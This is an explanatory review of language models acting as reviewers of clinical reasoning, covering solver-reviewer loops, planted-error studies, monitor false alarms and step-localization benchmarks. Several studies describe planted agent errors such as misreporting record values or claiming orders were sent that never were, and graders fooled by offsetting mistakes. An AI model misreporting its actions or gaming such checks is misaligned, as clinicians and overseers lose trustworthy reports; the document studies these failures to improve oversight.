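# Language models as reviewers of multi-step clinical reasoning: finding errors, correcting them and ending the loop

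## How a reviewing model fits into a clinical analysis

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to write new text. Given a patient's record and a question, it can write a clinical analysis that explains which findings matter, what they suggest and what treatment follows. In some clinical systems, a second language model, or the same one with new instructions, checks the analysis before anyone acts on it. It either accepts the analysis or returns it with objections, in which case the first model revises and resubmits it. The model that writes the analysis is called the solver, and the model that checks it is called the reviewer. When one model does both without any outside information, the process is called self-review.

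A reviewing model checks another model's clinical reasoning much as a hospital pharmacist checks a prescription before filling it and calls the ward if the dose looks wrong. But the pharmacist was trained separately from the prescriber, while two language models may have learned from much the same text and have the same gaps. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in health care, warn that a model that can generate a flawed recommendation may also endorse one.

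### A case in four steps

Clinical systems usually have the solver write out its steps, sometimes with calls to tools such as a laboratory database or a calculator. This record, including the tool calls, is the reasoning trace, and in diagnosis it can be long. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of clinical thinking that such systems try to reproduce: listing possible diagnoses, gathering evidence that tells them apart, and fitting the findings into one account that supports a plan. A dosing question is simpler and makes a clearer example.

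Take an invented patient, a woman of 80 who weighs 54 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, and doctors use its level to estimate how well the kidneys filter. She needs a hypothetical drug. Patients whose creatinine clearance is above 30 mL/min take the full dose, and everyone else takes half. The solver writes:

1. Extract: female, age 80, weight 54 kg, creatinine 1.3 mg/dL.
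2. Calculate: by the Cockcroft-Gault formula, clearance is (140 − 80) × 54 ÷ (72 × 1.3) = 34.6 mL/min.
3. Interpret: 34.6 is above the cut-off of 30.
4. Decide: give the full dose.

The solver left out the factor of 0.85 that the formula uses for women. The correct clearance is 34.6 × 0.85 = 29.4 mL/min, which is below the cut-off, so she should take half the dose. Only step 2 contains a mistake of its own. Steps 3 and 4 would be correct if the clearance were 34.6 mL/min, so a reader who starts at step 3 will find nothing to object to.

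The slip is realistic. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models handle medical calculations, gives the missing 0.85 as its example of an error type it calls demographic adjustment failure.

### Checking the answer and checking its steps

In this case the wrong step produces a wrong dose, so anyone who knows the right dose can see that something went wrong. If her creatinine were 1.0, the clearance would be 45.0 without the factor and 38.3 with it. Both are above 30, so the full dose would be correct, and checking only the answer would miss the same mistake. The omission changes the dose only for women whose true clearance is between 25.5 and 30, so a solver could keep making it for a long time before it led to a wrong dose.

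Wang and colleagues found a real instance in MedCalc-Bench, a public set of about a thousand medical calculation tasks. The benchmark counts a numerical answer as correct if it falls within 5% of the reference. The patient had a measured sodium of 127 mEq/L and a blood glucose of 527 mg/dL. Very high glucose lowers the measured sodium, so doctors correct for it. The reference formula adds 0.024 mEq/L for every mg/dL of glucose above 100, which gives 137.2. The model used the wrong coefficient, 0.016, and did not subtract 100 from the glucose value. The two mistakes partly offset each other, giving 135.4. The benchmark accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so it marked this answer correct.

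Their alternative is to check the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer separately, with a much tighter numerical tolerance, and to pass a case only if all four are correct. The sodium answer then fails on its formula and final answer but passes on extraction and arithmetic. Unlike this grader, a reviewer in a clinic has no reference formula or values to check against, so it has to establish that 0.85 belongs in step 2 from its own medical knowledge or from something it can look up.

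Checking steps, unlike checking answers, requires deciding whether a step is wrong when it follows correctly from an earlier error, as step 3 does in the creatinine case. Wang and colleagues' formal rule makes step 3 wrong, because a step can be correct only if the step before it is correct. Yet their arithmetic check ignores whether the formula was appropriate, so the sums in the sodium case pass. Both conventions are defensible. The first tests whether a statement is true of the patient, and the second tests whether it follows from what came before. Asking for the earliest faulty step avoids having to choose between them, since in the creatinine case that is step 2 under either convention.

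Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, hold that a correct final answer should still score poorly on reasoning if the steps behind it are invalid or incomplete. They also caution that a model's written rationale may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so they score only the reasoning visible in the response, which they call expressed clinical reasoning. The same limit applies to any model that reviews a written trace. It can check whether the steps are sound, but it cannot tell whether the solver used them to reach its answer.

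### The loop as an algorithm

The whole arrangement fits in a few lines:

1. The solver reads the case and writes a reasoning trace that ends in an answer.
2. The reviewer reads the case and the trace. If it accepts, the system returns the answer and stops.
3. If it rejects, it writes a critique, which may name the step where the reasoning first went wrong.
4. The solver revises that step, or the whole analysis, and reruns whatever depends on the change.
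5. The system adds one to its count of cycles. If the count is below the cap, the maximum number it allows, it goes back to line 2. Otherwise it stops.

A cycle is one pass of review, revision and rerun. One cycle could be enough in the creatinine case. The reviewer points to the missing factor, the solver recalculates 29.4, and steps 3 and 4 come out differently without further correction.

The result depends on how a system fills in these lines. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) give an explicit version in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. They built it for mathematics, science and commonsense questions and did not test it on clinical cases. Their solver writes one step at a time and, after a rejection, looks for the first faulty step. The program then discards that step and everything after it, and resumes from the last good one. For the 80-year-old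 woman, the system would keep the extracted data and rewrite steps 2 to 4.

Their algorithm can stop in two ways without accepting an answer. If the model has rejected an answer but then cannot find a faulty step, the program returns the rejected answer anyway. If the program reaches its maximum number of cycles, it returns the latest rewrite without reviewing it. In both cases the system returns an unverified answer, meaning one that its reviewer never accepted, though it may well be right.

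Other designs divide the work differently. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparison methods, a single model criticises and rewrites its own calculation until it reports no error, for at most five rounds. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), on drawing inferences from clinical statements, gives revision to a third component, a refiner that makes the corrections its verifier specifies. *VERGE* (Hooman et al., 2026), a system that extracts symptoms from clinical notes, also uses a refiner and sends any label the refiner changes back to the verifier.

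### Four abilities

A language model needs four different abilities to correct itself in this loop, and it may be good at one and poor at another.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines three abilities for a model given a school mathematics problem and a worked solution. Detection means judging whether the solution is correct. First-error localization means naming the step *k* at which an incorrect solution first goes wrong. Correction means producing a new solution whose final answer matches the known right one, with or without being told *k*. Samanta and colleagues make the same division under slightly different names. The fourth ability, stopping, means recognising that the present answer is good enough to return.

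Under Li's definitions, a solution contains an error only when its final answer is wrong. This makes errors easy to measure, because a computer can compare two numbers. But the variant with a creatinine of 1.0, where the dose is right and step 2 is wrong, would count as error-free. Any detection figure therefore depends on whether the experimenters meant to check the final answer or the steps.

The creatinine case shows that detecting, localizing and correcting an error are separate abilities. A reviewer might reject the analysis because a full dose seems too much for a frail woman of 80. It has detected an error but wrongly placed it in step 4. The solver could then halve the dose and leave the figure of 34.6 in the record, where it would be used for the next drug decision. A reviewer that points to step 2 has localized the error, but the solver still needs to know the missing factor to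 correct it. Some systems use a process reward model for localization, which is trained to score each step of a trace as correct or incorrect.

Ma and colleagues note that systems of several interacting models risk deadlocks and infinite loops, and they recommend distinct proposer and critic roles with strict termination conditions. The agent in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, which works through long cancer records, plans its tool calls and sets its stopping conditions before it retrieves any evidence. A cap or other termination condition guarantees only that the process ends. To stop well, the reviewer must also accept correct answers when they appear, such as 29.4 and half a dose, rather than keep finding fault with them.

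### What can follow a rejection

A reviewer raises a false alarm when it rejects a correct step or answer. Because some rejections are false alarms, a rejection can lead to four outcomes, depending on whether the answer is correct before and after the revision.

| Outcome | Before | After | In the creatinine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | wrong | right | The solver adds the factor of 0.85 and changes the full dose to half |
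| Damage | right | wrong | The solver had 29.4 and half the dose; the reviewer wrongly objects to the factor, and the solver changes to the full dose |
| Miscorrection | wrong | wrong in a new way | The solver drops the full dose and advises against the drug altogether |
| No change | right or wrong | the same | The solver defends its answer, or rewords the trace and keeps the dose |

Some writers use plainer labels: *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, for one, speaks of incorrect-to-correct and correct-to-incorrect revisions.

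Only the first two outcomes change a system's accuracy. The change equals the number of repaired answers minus the number of damaged ones, divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a solver gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer rejects 60 of the 100 wrong answers, and revision repairs 30 of them. It also rejects 90 of the 900 right answers, and revision damages 27 of those. The 150 rejections produce a net gain of only three correct answers. A better solver leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to damage, so a reviewer that helps a weak solver can fail to help a strong one or even lower its accuracy.

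A miscorrection does not affect the accuracy score, but it may determine whether the patient gets too much of a drug or none. The four outcomes also classify only the final answers, not the steps that led to them. If the solver applied the factor of 0.85 twice, it would get the wrong clearance, 25.0, but still reach the right dose, and this would be counted as a repair.

### Where clinical systems use the loop

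Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies of health-care systems built on language models, most of them published in 2025. Eight studies were of conversational agents, such as those used for mental health support or as simulated patients for teaching. Seventeen were of systems that handled documentation and other workflow, and 18 were of systems that supported diagnosis or treatment decisions. They describe iterative self-correction as a core mechanism in all three groups, partly because they included only systems with a self-correcting loop. The review therefore cannot show how common such loops are in clinical AI generally. Most of the testing took place in simulations or laboratories.

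*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in *Nature* in February 2026) describes DeepRare, one of the more elaborate examples of a clinical system with a reviewing model. DeepRare drafts a list of candidate diseases from a patient's symptoms and, where available, genetic data. It then searches the medical literature for each candidate, and the same language model that drafted the list uses the results to judge it again. If the model rejects every candidate, the system collects more evidence about the patient and repeats the process. Each check goes beyond self-review because it uses information that the first draft lacked.

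The critic can also be optional. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic agent that runs entirely on a hospital's own computers, and tested it both alone and with a second agent that criticises its list of possible diagnoses.

*Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (Huang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoTrust, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about ultrasound videos of the heart. A solver gives an answer with the visual evidence for it, and a verifier checks whether the evidence supports the answer. If the support is weak, a retry module uses the critique to answer again, and the verifier examines the new answer. The system keeps the original unless the revision has stronger support, a safeguard that the basic algorithm lacks. This rule is meant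 to prevent revisions that make an answer worse, but it works only as far as the verifier can tell a well-supported answer from a badly supported one.

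## Which clinical errors a reviewer notices

An experimenter measuring which errors a reviewer notices has to know where the errors are, and the surest way to know is to plant them. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct reasoning traces, planted one clinical error in each copy, and had six language models judge the originals and the copies separately.

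The traces come from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for AI agents working in a simulated hospital record. An agent can request data, such as a magnesium result, and submit orders, such as a dose of magnesium. Only three of the tasks call for a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 more on replacing potassium or magnesium. Two models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice. A run qualified as an original only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader, which has the reference answers, and a stricter rule-based checker. Where no suitable run existed, Ghafouri scripted one from the reference solution. This gave 193 originals, of which 56 were scripted, including 32 of the 34 with a drug order. The results on dosing therefore come mostly from traces that no model wrote.

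Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies covering eight types of error, such as an order for the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a missing laboratory check. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as reordered fields, and these edits made little difference to the verdicts.

The reviewers were Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, the medically trained counterpart of Gemma 3 27B. All six are open-weight models, so a hospital can download them and run them without sending patient data elsewhere. They are much less capable than the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

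### Paired discrimination

The obvious way to score a reviewer is by recall, also called sensitivity: the share of faulty traces that it flags. But a reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall and is useless. Ghafouri instead uses paired discrimination, written Δ, which is how much more often a reviewer flags a faulty copy than its correct original:

Δ = P(flag | faulty copy) − P(flag | correct original)

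A perfect reviewer has a Δ of 1. A reviewer whose flags are unrelated to the error has a Δ of 0, whether it flags every trace, none, or a random half. If a reviewer flags 90 of 100 faulty copies and 60 of their 100 originals, its recall is 90% but its Δ is 0.30. A reviewer that flags 50 of the copies and 5 of the originals has a lower recall, 50%, but a higher Δ, 0.45.

When the reviewers saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct traces and about the same share of the faulty ones. Someone who looked only at recall would have concluded that they caught more than half of the errors. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, Δ was −0.01.

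That result follows logically, because the reviewer reads the same text in both cases. In the dosing example with a creatinine of 1.0, the answer is "give the full dose" whether or not the solver remembered the factor of 0.85. Δ was also about zero when the error did change the answer, which logic alone doesn't guarantee. A misreported potassium result looks like any other potassium result to a reviewer that cannot see the record.

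### What the reviewer has to see

Ghafouri gave the reviewers four levels of access. These figures are averages over the six models when the instruction was to check each step:

| What the reviewer sees | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the solver's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
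| The same, plus the solver's written reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing reviewers the results returned from the record, as well as the tool calls, raised Δ by 0.39 across all errors. Much of that gain came from fewer false alarms. A reviewer that sees an order for potassium but not the potassium level cannot tell whether the order was justified, and these models objected to many justified orders.

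When the reviewer saw the full trace, including the reasoning, Δ was 0.75 overall. Including the reasoning did not change the overall Δ, and it lowered Δ by 0.18 for misreported values. Ghafouri does not test why. Perhaps an explanation built around a wrong number makes that number look better supported than it is. In a review loop, the tool outputs are clearly worth passing to the reviewer, but there is little reason to pass on the solver's explanation.

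The reviewer's instructions mattered less than the evidence it saw. When the material was the same, asking for an overall judgement, a step-by-step check or a clinical safety checklist review changed Δ by at most 0.10.

### The errors that get through

The next table shows how many faulty copies the reviewers flagged when they had the full trace. The last column is for the rule-based checker.

| Planted error | Copies | Average reviewer | Majority of the six | Rule-based checker |
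|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Order that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Order reported as placed but never sent | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
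| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |

Misreported values, where the solver reports a different number from the one the record returned, are by far the hardest errors to notice. Their Δ was only 0.45. Ghafouri graded each planted error by its potential harm, using fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed. Most of the reviewers missed 18 errors in the two most harmful grades, and all 18 were misreported values.

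The reviewers sometimes found the discrepancy but did not treat it as a reason to object. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that accompanied a verdict of "safe", and in nine of them the reviewer acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

The table's 95% for skipped laboratory checks is again only recall. Their Δ was at most 0.74, so the reviewers must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals these copies came from. Ghafouri had predicted that missing steps would be easier to detect than wrong values such as doses and units, but wrong values were easier, by 0.22.

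MedGemma's failures are the most worrying, because it missed four of the nine copies that contained a tenfold overdose. The other five models, including Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size, caught all nine. MedGemma also did worse than Gemma overall, with a Δ of 0.73 against 0.81. Nine cases are too few for a reliable miss rate, but they show that medical training does not guarantee that a model will review doses safely.

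### More reviewers, or a few rules

Combining all six reviewers raised Δ to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single model. The gain is small because the models tend to miss the same errors. Voting helps only where most reviewers are right, and it can make detection worse elsewhere. A majority vote caught 35% of the misreported values, compared with 49% for the average reviewer.

Combining the reviewers with the rule-based checker worked much better. The checker is an ordinary program that checks that the patient is the right one, that the required laboratory result came before the order, that the dose is correct, that reported values appear in the record's responses, and that the solver sent the orders it reported. It has the full record but not the benchmark's reference answers. Alone it caught 71% of the planted errors, compared with the 87% that a majority of the reviewers caught, and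 together they caught 97%.

The checker and the reviewers do so well together because they miss different errors. The checker accepts any valid code, so it missed every wrong code, but the reviewers caught them all. The checker caught every order that contradicted a laboratory result, a type of error on which the reviewers were weaker. According to the table, only misreported values can have escaped both, so the 3% that both missed amounts to roughly a fifth of that type.

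I would not expect 97% elsewhere, would be the natural reaction of a cautious hospital, and there are good grounds for it.

The checker's rules closely match the types of error Ghafouri planted and suit short, well-defined tasks. Every original also had to pass the checker to enter the study, so the experiment could not measure how often the checker rejects correct work.

The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the errors, but it accepted all 38 traces with a skipped laboratory check.

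### When errors are rare

Ghafouri planted errors in most of the traces that the reviewers saw. A good solver makes far fewer, and that changes what a warning means. Let *p* be the share of cases that are faulty, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged case really is faulty is:

P(faulty | flagged) = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

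Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best reviewers, had a sensitivity of 85%. Its published false-alarm rate is 3% after rounding, and about 2.6%, or five of the 193 originals, reproduces Ghafouri's results. Suppose it reviews 10,000 cases and 1% are faulty:

- Of the 100 faulty cases, it flags 85.
- Of the 9,900 correct cases, it flags 2.6%, or about 257.
- Of the 342 warnings, 85 are right, which is 25%.

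If 5% of the cases are faulty, 63% of the warnings are correct. These figures are uncertain because they depend on only five false alarms. A 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from roughly 1% to 6%, so if 1% of the cases were faulty, between 13% and 44% of the warnings would be correct.

The same calculation changes which reviewer looks best. At 1% prevalence, gpt-oss 120B catches 96 of the 100 faulty cases, but its false-alarm rate is 14%, so only about 6% of its warnings are right. The smaller gpt-oss 20B catches only 71, but about 40% of its warnings are right. In a loop, each false alarm sends a correct answer back to the solver, which may introduce an error when revising it.

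Whether a 1% error rate is realistic depends on the solver. The checker found at least one broken rule in 25% of the unedited runs by Ghafouri's two agents. At that rate, about 92% of Gemma's warnings would be right. As solvers improve, a larger share of the warnings will therefore be false. Gemma's acceptance would still be informative at a 1% error rate, since only about 1 in 640 of the cases it accepts would be faulty.

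### Pointing at the right sentence

Research on clinical notes has found a pattern similar to the verdicts that mentioned a discrepancy and then called the trace safe. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Each note with an error had a correct version that differed in one sentence, such as the one naming the bacterium that caused an infection. The models saw one note at a time and had to cite their evidence and say whether the note contained an error.

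Zhang and Beheshti count a pair of notes as right if the model flags the faulty note and clears the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that. The best of the 15, Qwen3 32B, reached 28%. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model they ran only on one English test set, reached 42%.

A score below 25% usually means that a model gives nearly every note the same verdict, not that its verdicts are worse than random. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty notes and 79% of the correct ones, so its verdicts were slightly better than random, but it rarely cleared a note. Such a model can still get a high F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are right. On balanced data, a model that always answers "error" gets an F1 of 0.67. On the main English test set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest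 scores on pairs, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

Zhang and Beheshti then looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the same English set, the models cited the sentence with the error in about 70% of these pairs, compared with about 13% expected from picking a sentence at random. In 38% of the pairs, they also cited the matching sentence in the correct note. Zhang and Beheshti call this the localization-judgment gap, meaning that the model finds the right place but cannot tell whether what is written there is wrong.

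A less flattering explanation, which they partly concede, is that a model might cite the sentence naming the diagnosis or the bacterium because it is often the most prominent one in a note, without having noticed anything wrong. Under either explanation, a critique that points to a crucial sentence is weak evidence against that sentence. In the creatinine case, for example, a reviewer that always objects to step 2 will be right only when the solver forgot the factor.

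Four models appear in both studies, and their results could hardly be more different:

| Model | Ghafouri: faulty / correct traces flagged | Zhang and Beheshti: faulty / correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 89% / 5% | 69% / 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% / 3% | 85% / 79% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% / 3% | 61% / 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% / 13% | 56% / 51% |

The prompts and languages differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the most likely reason for the difference is that Ghafouri's reviewers could compare the solver's actions with a task and a record, while a model reading a single note has to rely on its training to identify which bacterium fits the symptoms. This might also explain why MedGemma did better than Gemma on the notes but worse on the traces, since medical training should help more with a medical question than with spotting a mismatch.

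Rewording the prompt changed how readily the models flagged errors but did not make them much better at telling notes with errors from notes without them. When Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" in ambiguous cases, seven of the 15 switched from flagging most notes to clearing most of them on at least one test set. At least 13 still scored below 25% with either prompt.

### What is missing from the page

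In all of those notes, the error was a wrong statement that the reviewer could read. Omissions can also be dangerous, but they leave the reviewer nothing to read. Reiter (2026), in *dont ignore omissions*, describes a study by Wu and colleagues of language models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases. The models gave advice that could cause serious harm in 23% of the cases, and 76% of those responses were harmful because they left something out.

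Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested reviewers on the notes that AI scribes write from recorded consultations. The reviewer reads the transcript and the note. The researchers built pairs of notes, one complete and the other with a single error. In 293 pairs the error was a missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, and in 202 it was an added or altered fact.

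They score a reviewer by how often it rates the faulty note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, this score equals 0.5 + Δ/2. They ran their main reviewer, GPT-5.4, with eight combinations of instructions, answer format and number of votes. It scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The simplest design scored 0.875 on added or altered facts (Δ = 0.75) and exactly 0.500 on omissions (Δ = 0).

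Telling the reviewer to also look for omissions mostly made it object more often. The yes-or-no versions with that instruction flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. An automated search for better prompts did not help either. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to check.

To catch omissions, one model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another then looks for each fact in the note. On a held-out set of transcript-note pairs, this raised the score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.79. When the reviewer was given the list but still asked for one overall score, the result was only 0.63, so most of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

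Averaging these verdicts can hide an omission, because a note covers about 38 facts and one missing fact barely changes the average. Flagging a note if any critical fact is absent works better. This rule caught 25% of the notes with an omission and 40% of those with a critical one, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. When GPT-5.4 was given a single long prompt to list and check the facts itself, with room to reason, it caught 37%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This was an improvement, but it still missed most omissions.

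Both methods nearly always failed when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else. If a finding has disappeared from the examination section but the assessment still refers to it, a search of the note still finds it. The rule caught none of 57 such cases and the long prompt caught four. The fact-by-fact method also had an overall score of only 0.66 on added or altered facts, because an invented finding does not make a note less complete. A system that uses this method needs a second check for false statements.

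Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same imbalance, scoring 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.68 on omissions, although it was better than GPT-5.4 at flagging single notes. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in radiology, where the models found most of the false findings planted in reports but undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and the physician who validated their results is a co-author, but they have released the benchmark and the prompts, so others can check the main finding.

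Ghafouri's reviewers flagged 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, although these are omissions too. An order for potassium is probably a cue to look for an earlier potassium result, whereas a note about a sore throat contains no cue that the patient also mentioned an allergy.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting a single error in correct reasoning produces two versions that differ only in that error. If a reviewer consistently treats them differently, the error is the reason. Natural errors rarely come with an otherwise identical correct version, and often nobody knows how many there are.

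A drawback of planting errors is that the experimenter chooses the mixture of types. About one in seven of Ghafouri's planted errors was a misreported value, and the average reviewer caught 84% of the whole set. If half of a solver's natural errors were misreported values, the same reviewer would catch closer to 70%. The detection rates for each type are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

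A planted error may also be easier to spot because it does not match the rest of the text. A solver that omits the factor of 0.85 carries 34.6 through every later step. If an experimenter changed only step 2 of a correct trace, step 3 would still contain 29.4, and the mismatch would reveal the error. Ghafouri reduced this problem by updating the final answer whenever it mentioned an altered value.

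Fox and colleagues tested whether their results held on other data. One of their best designs scored 0.94 on the added or altered facts they had planted, but 0.83 on errors that physicians had written into a separate set of clinical texts. They also tried their methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. On these, the critical-fact rule caught 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but it also flagged 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found nothing. Real notes have more gaps than a note with one planted omission, and the audit probably missed some of them. A threshold that works on planted errors therefore has to be reset on real ones.

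The most encouraging evidence on natural errors comes from radiology. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 1,551 errors that radiologists at one Chinese hospital had made in routine work. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found 89% of them in the main test set. In a smaller set it found 83%, about the same as radiologists, and raised false alarms on 3% of error-free reports. It also found 94% of the errors planted in English reports, but the difference in language makes this figure hard to compare with the others.

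These results probably overstate somewhat how well the models detect errors. Zhou and colleagues used models including DeepSeek-R1 to help find candidate errors for the answer key, so errors that the models missed were less likely to be included, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. They also left out errors that someone could confirm only by looking at the images again. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the remaining omissions in the main test set, but a reader could detect these from the report itself, unlike a missing allergy that appears only in a transcript.

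These were also human errors. A solver's natural errors may come from gaps in its training that the reviewer shares, as Genovese and colleagues warned. Planted errors and tired radiologists' slips do not test for this. The scribe notes come closer because AI products wrote them, but the vendors do not disclose which models they use, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.4 was reviewing the output of a closely related model.

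## Finding the earliest faulty step

A reviewer that notices an error still has to locate it. One mistake can make several later steps look wrong, or it can be hard to find when the later steps look sensible.

In the creatinine case, steps 3 and 4 follow validly from the false clearance in step 2, which is the only step that needs repair. Researchers disagree about whether to count the later two as faulty. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) introduces PARC, a method that would label step 2 a native error and steps 3 and 4 accumulation errors, meaning valid steps built on a false premise. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) counts a valid inference from a false premise as an error only if the step itself states something false, so only step 2 is faulty. A reviewer that flags only step 2 therefore finds every faulty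 step under the PULSE rule and a third of them under PARC, but its first-error score is the same under both.

Developers can also use the location of the first error to decide what to repair. In their study of medical calculations, Wang and colleagues counted how often each stage was the first to go wrong among the failed cases. The formula was the first thing to go wrong in 72% of failures when their system had to recall formulas, and in 21% when it could look them up.

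The earliest error matters less when the solver goes on to correct it. A solver may write 34.6, remember that the patient is a woman, and change the figure to 29.4 before continuing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that a checker that stops at the first mistake will mark down such a trace even though it recovers. In a loop, the step worth finding is the earliest error that the solver has not already corrected.

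### How MedPRMBench plants errors

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MedPRMBench*, a medical test of step checking that is much larger than the planted-error studies in the previous section. They took questions from seven public sets and kept those that GPT-4o mini got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. One set includes expert-written reasoning. For the other six, they used reasoning written by Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2, but only if it reached the right answer.

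They then marked which steps in each trace were prerequisites for others and which mattered for safety. For each question they chose one to three of 14 error types, and a language model rewrote the affected steps. It might replace a medical fact with a false one, invent a test result, delete a prerequisite, remove a safety check, alter a number or narrow the list of possible diagnoses. A program compared the original and rewritten traces to confirm which steps had changed. In one example, step 5 of the faulty trace invents a result for AFP, a blood marker of some tumours. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the trace still reaches the correct diagnosis.

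Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidates. In nearly all cases, one physician annotated the trace and another checked the result. When the physicians corrected the labels, the researchers kept the correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. Otherwise they dropped the question, which removed 1,600 candidates, or 11%. Physicians probably understood some of these cases when the models did not, so the finished test may be easier for models than one based on the physicians' judgement alone.

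The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a faulty trace, and 113,910 labelled steps in total. Another 6,870 questions are for training. Across both sets, faulty traces average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are faulty, and the first error comes at step 3.2 on average. A reviewer therefore reads about two correct steps before reaching the first error. About six more steps follow it, and about four of those are correct.

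Even physicians do not fully agree on which steps are wrong. Two physicians independently annotated each of 1,000 expert-written traces and gave the same label to 84.7% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69. Both physicians could see the original trace and the system's proposed labels, which probably raised their agreement.

### Strict and loose scores

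The reviewers in this test mark every step as correct or faulty. In the main results, a reviewer gets credit for finding the first error if it flags that step, even if it also flags other steps. GPT-5.4 flags the first error in 83.0% of the faulty traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 83.4%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on their training questions, which raised its score from 57.9% to 92.3%.

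A reviewer that flagged every step of every trace would get a perfect score on this loose measure. QwQ-32B flags the first faulty step in 89.9% of traces, more often than GPT-5.4 or Claude, but it accepts only 15.9% of the correct steps. A solver that acted on QwQ-32B's earliest objection would nearly always start by rewriting a correct step.

A strict measure gives credit only if the first step that the reviewer flags is also the first faulty one. The trained model scores 89.0% on it. Zheng and colleagues give strict scores only for the models they trained, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the first error is at step 3 and the reviewer's verdicts on different steps are independent. To locate the error strictly, it has to accept two correct steps and then flag the third:

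strict rate ≈ (share of correct steps accepted)² × loose rate

| Reviewer | Loose rate | Correct steps accepted | Estimated strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.9% | 15.9% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.4% | 69.1% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 74.3% | 46% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 92.3% | 95.2% | 84% |

The estimate for the trained model is five points below its measured score, so the other estimates may also be somewhat too low, but no plausible correction would put QwQ-32B ahead of GPT-5.4.

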